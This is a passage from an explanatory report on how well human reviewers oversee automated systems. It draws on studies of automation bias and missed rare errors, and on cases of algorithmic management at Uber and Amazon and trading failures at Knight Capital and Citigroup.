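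The clearest sign of bias is that people get a question wrong with the system's help when they would have got it right alone. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice, participants misclassified about 35% of the samples, while people without the AI misclassified 4% of the same samples. Telling participants that the AI could make errors reduced their error rate only to 32%. The warning seemed to help more in a second phase, when warned participants got 15% of these samples wrong, compared with 24% for the unwarned. Doctors also make more mistakes when a diagnostic system misleads them.

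Other results could reflect either bias or a reasonable wish to save effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. They were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra work, as the effort model would predict. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people with more favourable attitudes to AI also made fewer corrections. It adds that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so one experiment cannot give a rate that applies everywhere.

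Expertise may help people spot a bad suggestion without protecting them from its influence. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers changed the listed prices of houses. Estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. Requarth also cites an experiment in which people used ChatGPT on law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. He acknowledges that nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own fields to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

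### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

Even a reviewer who wants to find errors is more likely to miss them as they become rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar effect among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed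 in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated, yet they missed fewer cancers.

The drop in detection can be steeper for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

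These findings suggest that as the claims office's software improves, the officer reviewing it will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. If Wolfe's rates held there, software that got half of 10,000 files wrong would make 5,000 errors, and the officer would miss 350 (7%). Software that got 1% wrong would make 100 errors, and she would miss 30 (30%). Customers would still be much better off with the more accurate software. These figures are only an illustration, because spotting a shape in an image is a different task from noticing a flaw in a written argument.

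Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them apart from other things about as well as when targets were more common, but they wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one. This is partly sensible, for the same reason that the officer should hesitate to override software that is nearly always right. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been correct, probably because they were repeatedly told that they had been right to report nothing. Most office workers get no such instant feedback, so the problem may be smaller for them than laboratory studies suggest. The shifts also tended to be bigger in small studies, which may mean that journals have published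 too few weak results.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. They asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for much of the effect of a target's rarity on how often people missed it. They do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because their evidence for leaving out a direct effect of rarity was often weak and many earlier studies had found one.

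The two explanations suggest different remedies. A manager could try to lower a high threshold by making reviewers expect more errors, while shorter shifts or more varied work might help with wandering attention. A third possible explanation is that people answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer if they can go back and correct an answer. Yet *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published nearly two decades later, describes the effect as stubborn and says it also affects airport screeners and drivers.

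### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what these problems mean for someone supervising a machine. In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers often automated what they could and left the rest to the operator, who usually had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Bainbridge saw several ironies in having an operator watch an automated system and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for something that hardly ever happens, so designers had given operators a job that suited them badly. Operators also needed practice to take over, but the machine now did the work that would have given them that practice. And because the machine would fail mainly in unusual conditions, they would have to be more skilled than ordinary operators when they took control. Bainbridge concluded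 that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Another irony is that if designers use a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do it faster, then the person cannot check each decision by repeating the computer's work. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A claims officer whose software compares a claim with a million earlier ones might notice that a refusal is cruel or absurd, but she could not tell that it was slightly too strict.

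Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. A user who is asked to approve one step after another may stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. To judge each step properly, she would have to remember the agent's plan and what it had already done while also pursuing her own goal. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using the agent gradually weakens the skills she needs to supervise it. Bainbridge's operators had years of manual experience, but someone who learns a job alongside an AI agent may never get that experience. Researchers have begun to measure how much skill people actually lose.

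### Who gets the blame

An officer may notice an error in the software's draft, know how to correct it and still approve the draft because overriding the software is riskier for her. If she approves a draft that is wrong, she can blame the software, its vendor and the managers who bought it. But a mistaken override is hers alone, and the file records that she rejected the correct answer.

Let x be the blame she expects for a wrong override and y the blame for wrongly following the software. If q is the probability that her override would be right, overriding reduces her expected blame only when:

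q > x / (x + y)

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for wrongly rejecting a draft and wrongly approving one, she needs to be more than 50% sure that a draft is wrong before she rejects it. If a wrong rejection brings four times as much blame as a wrong approval, she needs to be more than 80% sure. She would then approve some drafts that she believed were probably wrong, even though she had read them carefully and had the authority to reject them.

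However, following the system does not always protect a person from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that human operators can similarly protect a technological system's reputation by taking the blame when it fails.

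One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that altitude, then stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argued that accounts centred on pilot error gave too little weight to how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of the situation. Her other main case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

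Fear of blame may therefore push reviewers to approve ordinary cases, yet they may still be blamed after a disaster. Most wrongful refusals attract little attention, so an officer learns that approving refusals is safe. If one becomes a scandal, investigators will find the officer's name on it and ask why she did not stop it.

An insurer could try to correct the imbalance by punishing officers more severely for errors they let through, but if the punishment were too severe, they would start overriding software that was right. The officer in the example, who is right 85% of the time, has about a 10% chance of being correct when she overrides the software. If she expected nine times as much blame for wrongly following the software as for wrongly overriding it, she would protect herself by overriding it whenever they disagreed, and the accuracy of her decisions would fall from 98% to 85%.

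## Who decides when software manages workers?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work to people or to monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss them. The insurer's software may manage the claims officer as well as her files. It can choose which claims she gets, time her on each one, compare her with her colleagues and draft a warning when she falls behind. She may lose control over her job if she can no longer spend an hour on a difficult claim. Her supervisor may lose control over decisions about her if he only signs warnings that the software has drafted.

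Workers can lose control over their work without managers losing authority to software, and the reverse can also happen. A supervisor who sets harsh targets and enforces them himself keeps his full authority, while his officers have little say in their work. An insurer could let software decide whom to dismiss but leave officers free to organise their day. Requiring a manager to approve every dismissal therefore helps workers only if the manager would sometimes decide differently from the software.

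### From the first task to dismissal

A warehouse worker's handheld scanner shows her which item to collect next and records when she scans it. Software turns those times into an hourly rate and compares it with a target. A low rate leads to a warning, and enough warnings lead to dismissal. A ride-hailing driver's app offers him trips at a set price, tracks his route and collects passengers' ratings. Other software looks for signs of fraud and can block his account, and he earns nothing from the company until someone restores the account.

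A manager can intervene in this process at several points. She might set the target, excuse a slow day before the software counts it, discuss a warning with the worker or cancel a dismissal. If she intervenes only at the end, she is in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's thesis examiner, who usually has to accept the finished document.

Software can also influence which workers a manager questions. Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"* describes documents from a labour dispute at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, New York. Managers had to find the worker with the most "time off task" and ask about each unproductive period, including trips to the toilet and wrong turns. They still decided whether to discipline the worker. But somebody always has the most time off task, even when everyone is working hard, so managers had to question a worker whether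 or not they saw a problem.

Much depends on what happens when a busy supervisor does nothing. Suppose software drafts 100 warnings, and she has time to examine 10 and rejects 5. Workers receive 95 warnings if the software sends every one she doesn't reject, but only 5 if each warning needs her approval. Her formal authority, time and judgment are the same in both cases, although in the second her employer may press her to approve the other 90 unread.

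### How many firms use it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The survey covered 15 uses of software, from scheduling shifts to punishing poor performance. The OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of American managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

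These figures do not measure how often software makes the decision. The OECD's definition includes software that only collects data about workers, even without AI, so an electronic clock that records when staff arrive could count. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers and 67% had tools that monitor them, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. American firms commonly used all three types, and more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. In every country, fewer firms used software to punish poor performance than to reward good performance.

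Most managers did not feel they had lost control. About 60% said the tools improved their decisions, partly because they had more information and more autonomy. Yet nearly two-thirds of those using the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, cited by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. The same tool could produce both reactions. A supervisor who sees every officer's error rate knows more about his staff, but if the software combines those figures into a score he cannot explain, he may have little basis for disagreeing with the score.

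The survey asked managers to judge their own decisions and did not ask the workers they managed. Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, most often written guidelines, but the OECD says researchers still need to find out how well these safeguards work.

### Uber's reviewers in court

Courts in Amsterdam have examined the human reviewers at Uber, the ride-hailing company, in unusual detail. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and the newer EU Platform Work Directive adds rules for app-based work. In 2020, drivers who had lost access to Uber's app went to court in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters, and argued that software had dismissed them.

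According to *Uber judgment*, law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, Uber's process began with a program that used dozens of rules to look for fraud. When the program flagged a driver, Uber's operational risk team investigated, following internal protocols. WageIndicator's *March 2021* summarizes the first ruling, which concerned four drivers, and says that Uber deactivated an account only if two employees agreed.

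In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made these decisions. It relied on Uber's explanation that specialists investigated each case, using their own knowledge and experience as well as the protocols. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court called this "meaningful human intervention".

Requiring two people to agree can be a strong protection. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false alarm only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if they follow the same protocol and look at the same screen, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could be as high as 20%.

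In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view and treated the dismissals as solely automated. It did so because it was not satisfied that the review, by a team in Krakow, Poland, was much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the words quoted by Turner (2023), who presents the drivers' side. Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before ending their access, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarises the judgment.

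The District Court accepted Uber's description of its review procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the staff had made a real difference. Under that procedure, either reviewer could have saved a driver's job by refusing to confirm the fraud. But if a road closure had forced a driver to take a detour, and nobody asked him about it, the reviewers could have confirmed the fraud in good faith. Records of how often they cleared flagged drivers, and on what evidence, would have helped to show whether their review affected the outcome.

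The drivers also brought a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. In 2021 the District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision about deductions from drivers' pay. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first Dutch ruling to recognise a right to such an explanation. On appeal, according to a WageIndicator summary, the drivers sought information about more of Ola's system, including a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three appeal rulings against Uber and Ola, Metikoš (2023) finds that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information.

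### What followed the ruling

Uber's drivers won their appeal but did not immediately learn why they had lost their work. The Court of Appeal had ordered the company to reveal the factors behind its decisions and roughly how much each counted. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, the court had also ruled that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold what drivers needed to understand those decisions.

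In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Penalties had reached €584,000 and were rising by €4,000 a day. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the ADCU, the union that supported the case, says Uber supplied more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. According to a news report republished in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, Uber maintained that "very specific circumstances" had led to the flags and that a human team had reviewed the decisions.

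In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824.99 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, CNIL, says that no human took part in these decisions. In the earlier court case, there were human reviewers, but the appeal court doubted that they mattered.

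Uber is appealing the fine and disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, Uber has since stopped the violations. Even a brief suspension can matter to a driver, because he loses trips until a reviewer restores his account.

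A newer case concerns decisions that Uber makes far more often. In a collective action, a Dutch foundation argues that Uber's software unlawfully decides which drivers receive each trip and how much they earn. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, cites a preliminary estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset began earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 67% earned less, by an average of £5,337. Consultants working for the foundation produced these estimates, and no court has yet ruled on them.

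Nobody could approve every Uber trip offer by hand without making passengers wait. People can still control the system by choosing its pricing and matching rules, checking how those rules affect drivers' pay, and changing the rules. This would keep Uber's managers in control, but drivers would gain a say only if they could see and dispute the rules.

### Amazon's automatic warnings

Amazon's warehouse system became public through a dispute over one dismissal in Baltimore. In September 2018, a lawyer for the company wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board, which handles complaints about unfair treatment of workers. The lawyer said the system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". According to a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, a worker who received two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within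 12 months would automatically get a termination notice.

CBS News reported that Amazon's Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of its workforce. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) brought these figures to light. Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process. It later said the letter had incorrectly described the system's decision-making power, according to the public radio station KUOW. Amazon also said it coached workers who fell short.

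The lawyer's description could be accurate even if supervisors had the power to override the software, because a supervisor can have the right to cancel a warning that software issued without their input. To tell who had real authority, we would need to know how many warnings supervisors cancelled and whether Amazon penalised them for doing so. We can't tell from the 300 dismissals, because some or all of those workers might also have lost their jobs under managers who used no software.

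The same kind of system may lead to very few dismissals if the company wants to keep its workers. In an account carried by Fortune (2022), a former employee who worked at Amazon until early 2022 said that managers joked during a labour shortage that written warnings didn't matter because the human resources department would cancel them. The employee said getting fired was "almost impossible". This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that human resources staff, rather than the software or floor managers, had the real authority over dismissals and could cancel penalties when Amazon needed workers.

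Later evidence confirms that automation continued but doesn't show how often people stepped in. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes internal documents about ADAPT, software that automatically identified Canadian workers for possible dismissal when they missed changing targets. A New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald reported that Amazon acknowledged some inadvertent firings but would not say how many people they had affected. A manager's right to cancel a dismissal helped those workers only if someone noticed the mistake in time.

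*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of fieldwork to study how Amazon warehouse workers respond to tracking and to managers' in-person interventions. The title refers to an older idea in the sociology of work, that employees make games out of meeting or beating their quotas. Such games can give a worker some control over her pace and make a shift more bearable, but she does not choose the quota.

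### When managers overrule the software

Amazon's managers have sometimes resisted software that directs how they assign staff. In spring 2019, executives told managers at the BFI4 warehouse to rely on a program called AutoFlow, which updated its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it, but their superiors mostly discouraged this. One department head told BloombergQuint that the early message was to let the train hit the wall so people could learn from it. He believed his team would have done better without the software.

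The experiment may have been sensible, because if managers had corrected every poor recommendation before anyone saw its effects, the programmers would have had less evidence of what was wrong. But the managers were told not to use their formal authority over staffing, so they had little real authority during the experiment.

Amazon faced the same problem again in 2026. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider investigation, describes managers who ignored recommendations from newer staffing software, asked engineers to turn off its controls or found ways around them. Some said it reacted too strongly to brief drops in package numbers, or moved workers away from urgent tasks. One asked whether it factored in that a large, strong worker could clear a backlog faster than a small 67-year-old colleague.

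These managers had information that the software apparently lacked, which is a good reason to override it. But some also wanted to keep more workers in their areas to protect their own productivity figures, and Amazon's documents describe overstaffing and altered time records that hid hours. A manager who keeps ten spare workers may improve her own department's results while another department falls behind. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her interests only partly match the company's, so her overrides don't always correct the software's mistakes.

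Amazon's planning documents proposed stricter enforcement of its software's recommendations and listed fewer manual interventions as a measure of success. Interventions could fall because the recommendations improved or because managers could no longer reject bad ones, and a drop alone would not show which had happened. According to one document, Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. But if Amazon enforced the recommendations everywhere, it could not see what managers would have done instead. It could learn more by enforcing them on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results with those from shifts on which managers decided.

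When Amazon first tested enforcement, one warehouse manager had to write and ask for someone to turn it off immediately. A product manager, who controlled it, did so within minutes. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes much of the resistance to how poorly the software accounts for context. Amazon says the messages came from a few managers in an early trial and do not reflect the current system. It also says that managers still make the final staffing decisions and the software only gives them better information.

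### Polish clerks who almost never changed the result

Poland's job centres show how rarely people might use a power that the rules clearly give them. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles using their answers to 24 questions on subjects such as age, skills and reasons for looking for work. The profile determined what help they could get. Those in the third profile, about a third of the total, could use few of the programmes open to others.

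A clerk conducted the interview and could change the profile afterwards. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed it in only 0.58% of cases. It attributed the low rate to clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Although clerks had formal authority over the profile, the scoring rules largely determined it.

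Panoptykon's reasons suggest that many clerks were not judging the profiles independently. Clerks might have rarely overridden the computer because they agreed with it, but it is hard to believe that 24 questions could place more than 99% of people correctly. The override rate could also understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk might steer the result by how she explained a question or recorded an answer, and the official figures would not count this as an override.

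The unemployed person had even less control. Someone who needed training but was assigned to the third profile might not get it, however well the clerk understood his situation. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because a ministerial regulation, instead of a law, set out which data the government collected. The ruling did not decide how much freedom clerks needed. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

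### Where people kept their discretion

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, have more freedom to work without the software's advice. When they start looking for candidates for a vacancy, a program recommends a list of people. They can use the list, ignore it, or add candidates they find themselves in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. They remain responsible for whom they contact.

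Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. They wanted to know whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of selection. Their measure was a ratio:

the share of qualified women selected / the share of qualified men selected

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a ratio of 0.8 means women's chances are 80% of men's. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the program. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

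Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry or how hard the vacancy was to fill, so some of the difference may come from the vacancies rather than from how people worked with the program. Fairness between men and women is only one part of a good hiring decision, and Jobindex does not know which candidates the employers hired.

Still, the Jobindex recruiters could look for evidence outside the system's proposal, and routinely did. On average they viewed 106 CVs and contacted 23 people for each vacancy. If they disliked the recommendations, they could find someone else. Uber's reviewers appear to have lacked this advantage, because a fraud reviewer who never speaks to the driver has only the evidence in front of her.

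Workers can also gain some control before a firm introduces the software. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and representatives from works councils, which represent employees inside a firm, discussed the design of a new system. They agreed on a design that they believed would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs. They were judging a proposal, not a system in use, so the experiment cannot show whether a firm would keep to the agreement if output fell short of its targets.

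## What kind of control do people keep over automated trading?

Orders on financial markets come even faster than Uber's trip offers. When software at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned in 2012, it made about 1,500 trades a second. Trading firms have largely stopped approving orders one by one. Their staff choose a strategy, set limits on the software and stop it if something goes wrong. This puts them over the loop, or on the loop while they watch the orders go out.

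On a traditional exchange floor, a trader agreed each sale with another person. Algorithmic trading replaced this. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in its *Final Notice* (2024) on the bank Citigroup, uses the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, in which a computer determines things such as whether to place an order, when, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. Often a person still makes one large decision, such as selling $58 million of shares, and software splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders. High-frequency traders also let their programs decide what to buy and sell, sometimes to profit from price moves that last a few milliseconds.

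### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was a hedge against a fall in the price of shares the company owned. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official inquiry's account of what happened next and adds an analysis of the trading records. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

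A target of 9% looks cautious, since it makes the program sell slowly in a quiet market. But the program's own sales can increase the volume it responds to. Let V be the number of contracts traded in one minute, so that the program sells 0.09V in the next. If fast traders then pass each of those contracts among themselves, so that it accounts for k trades in all, the program adds this much to the next minute's volume:

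0.09 × k × V

When k is more than about 11, this is greater than V, and both volume and selling grow every minute even if no one else sells. The real market had many other sellers, but volume did grow. During the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, traders exchanged nearly eight times as many contracts per minute as they had earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. If that was 9% of all trading, the total was about 30,000 contracts a minute.

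High-frequency traders were among the first to buy what the program sold. As the price fell, they sold their holdings and took the last offers to buy at each price before slower traders could. The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. IFM (2011), a financial education body, explains that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but the exchange completes no trades. Speed therefore gave traders no advantage during the pause, and buyers had time to return. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

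The exchange stopped the market automatically at 2:45:28, under a rule people had written earlier. They could not have made that decision in time any other way. But the rule covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

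Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with offences that included spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he had placed thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash. Whatever his part in it, the fund company had let its program sell at any price. A minimum price would have stopped the company's own selling, although other sellers might still have started a fall.

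### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight's accident started with a copying mistake. In the summer of 2012, the firm was updating its order router, the program that split orders and sent them to exchanges, so that its customers could join a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not ask anyone else to check.

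Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server on 1 August 2012, Power Peg started up and kept sending child orders even after the customers' orders were complete.

Knight had an hour and a half to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

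Over the next 45 minutes, the router processed just 212 customer orders but made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

As soon as the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The position eventually reached $6.65 billion. If it had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit either, so whoever was watching had to already know it, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

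The engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Wiener's warning about off switches applies here. Knight could have disconnected the router at any time, but its staff did not understand what was happening and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system before they had found the cause.

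### Citigroup in London, 2022

At Citigroup, the software worked mostly as designed but received the wrong instruction. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. According to the FCA, this created 349 orders across 13 countries, worth $444 billion in total.

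The trader checked the size of the basket, but in a field whose price feed had failed. The software used a price of −1 instead of the real one, about $7,684, so the field showed −58,000,000, close enough to the 58 million the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard" blocks, which nobody on the desk could override, but most were "soft". The trader dismissed all the soft ones with one click, as people who see frequent warnings tend to do. A final screen showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

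The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them before they left the trader's system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
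| Citigroup sold these shares before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |
| Total | 349 | $444 billion |

Automatic blocks and suspensions stopped $411 billion, or about 93% of the basket. The seven rejected orders were luck, because some markets were closed for a public holiday. The execution software also spread its sales over the whole day, which kept most of the remaining orders out of the market. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. One index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

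A limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and it stood at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the bank had never introduced it in London. London limited each order to $2 billion, which was too high to help much because the orders in the basket averaged $1.3 billion. The bank also blocked orders that were very large compared with a share's normal daily trading, but only if they went straight to an exchange instead of through its execution software. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled the entire basket if it had covered those orders too. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years.

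People were also monitoring the orders, but they helped very little. The team that normally did this had handed over to another desk because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within a few seconds and passed none of them on. While share prices fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team e-mailed about the problem at 9:31. The trader had already noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing them.

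In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200, after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33,880,000, bringing the total to about £61.6 million.

### Which controls act in time

Pre-trade limits block an order before it can reach the market and do harm. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to set credit or capital limits in advance and block orders that exceed them. Brokers must also block orders that look like duplicates or have a clearly mistaken price or size. The SEC found that Knight's monitoring screen could not meet these requirements because it showed positions only after the trades had happened.

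The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since 2018 and sets similar requirements for limits and testing. Technical rules under it also require firms to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Britain kept much the same rules after leaving the EU.

A kill switch is used only after something has gone wrong, and it cannot reverse completed trades, but it can limit the damage. If Knight had used one after a minute, it would have been left with about $150 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion, assuming they built up at the average rate. Whoever operates the switch must first recognise the problem, which monitoring is supposed to help with. In the Knight and Citigroup cases, the useful alerts went to people who did not read them or did not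 connect them with what they were seeing.

Trading halts also come after the first damage, but they protect the rest of the market from the firm that caused it. Soon after the flash crash, US exchanges began testing a rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses, followed by an organised reopening, over taxes or limits on fast traders. But halts do not always work. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares despite the new rules.

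Regulators also want particular people to answer for these controls. The US rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply with it. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate five months before the accident, but it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with similar wording, and all believed that Knight met the rule. But Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the signatures gave no real assurance about that risk. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

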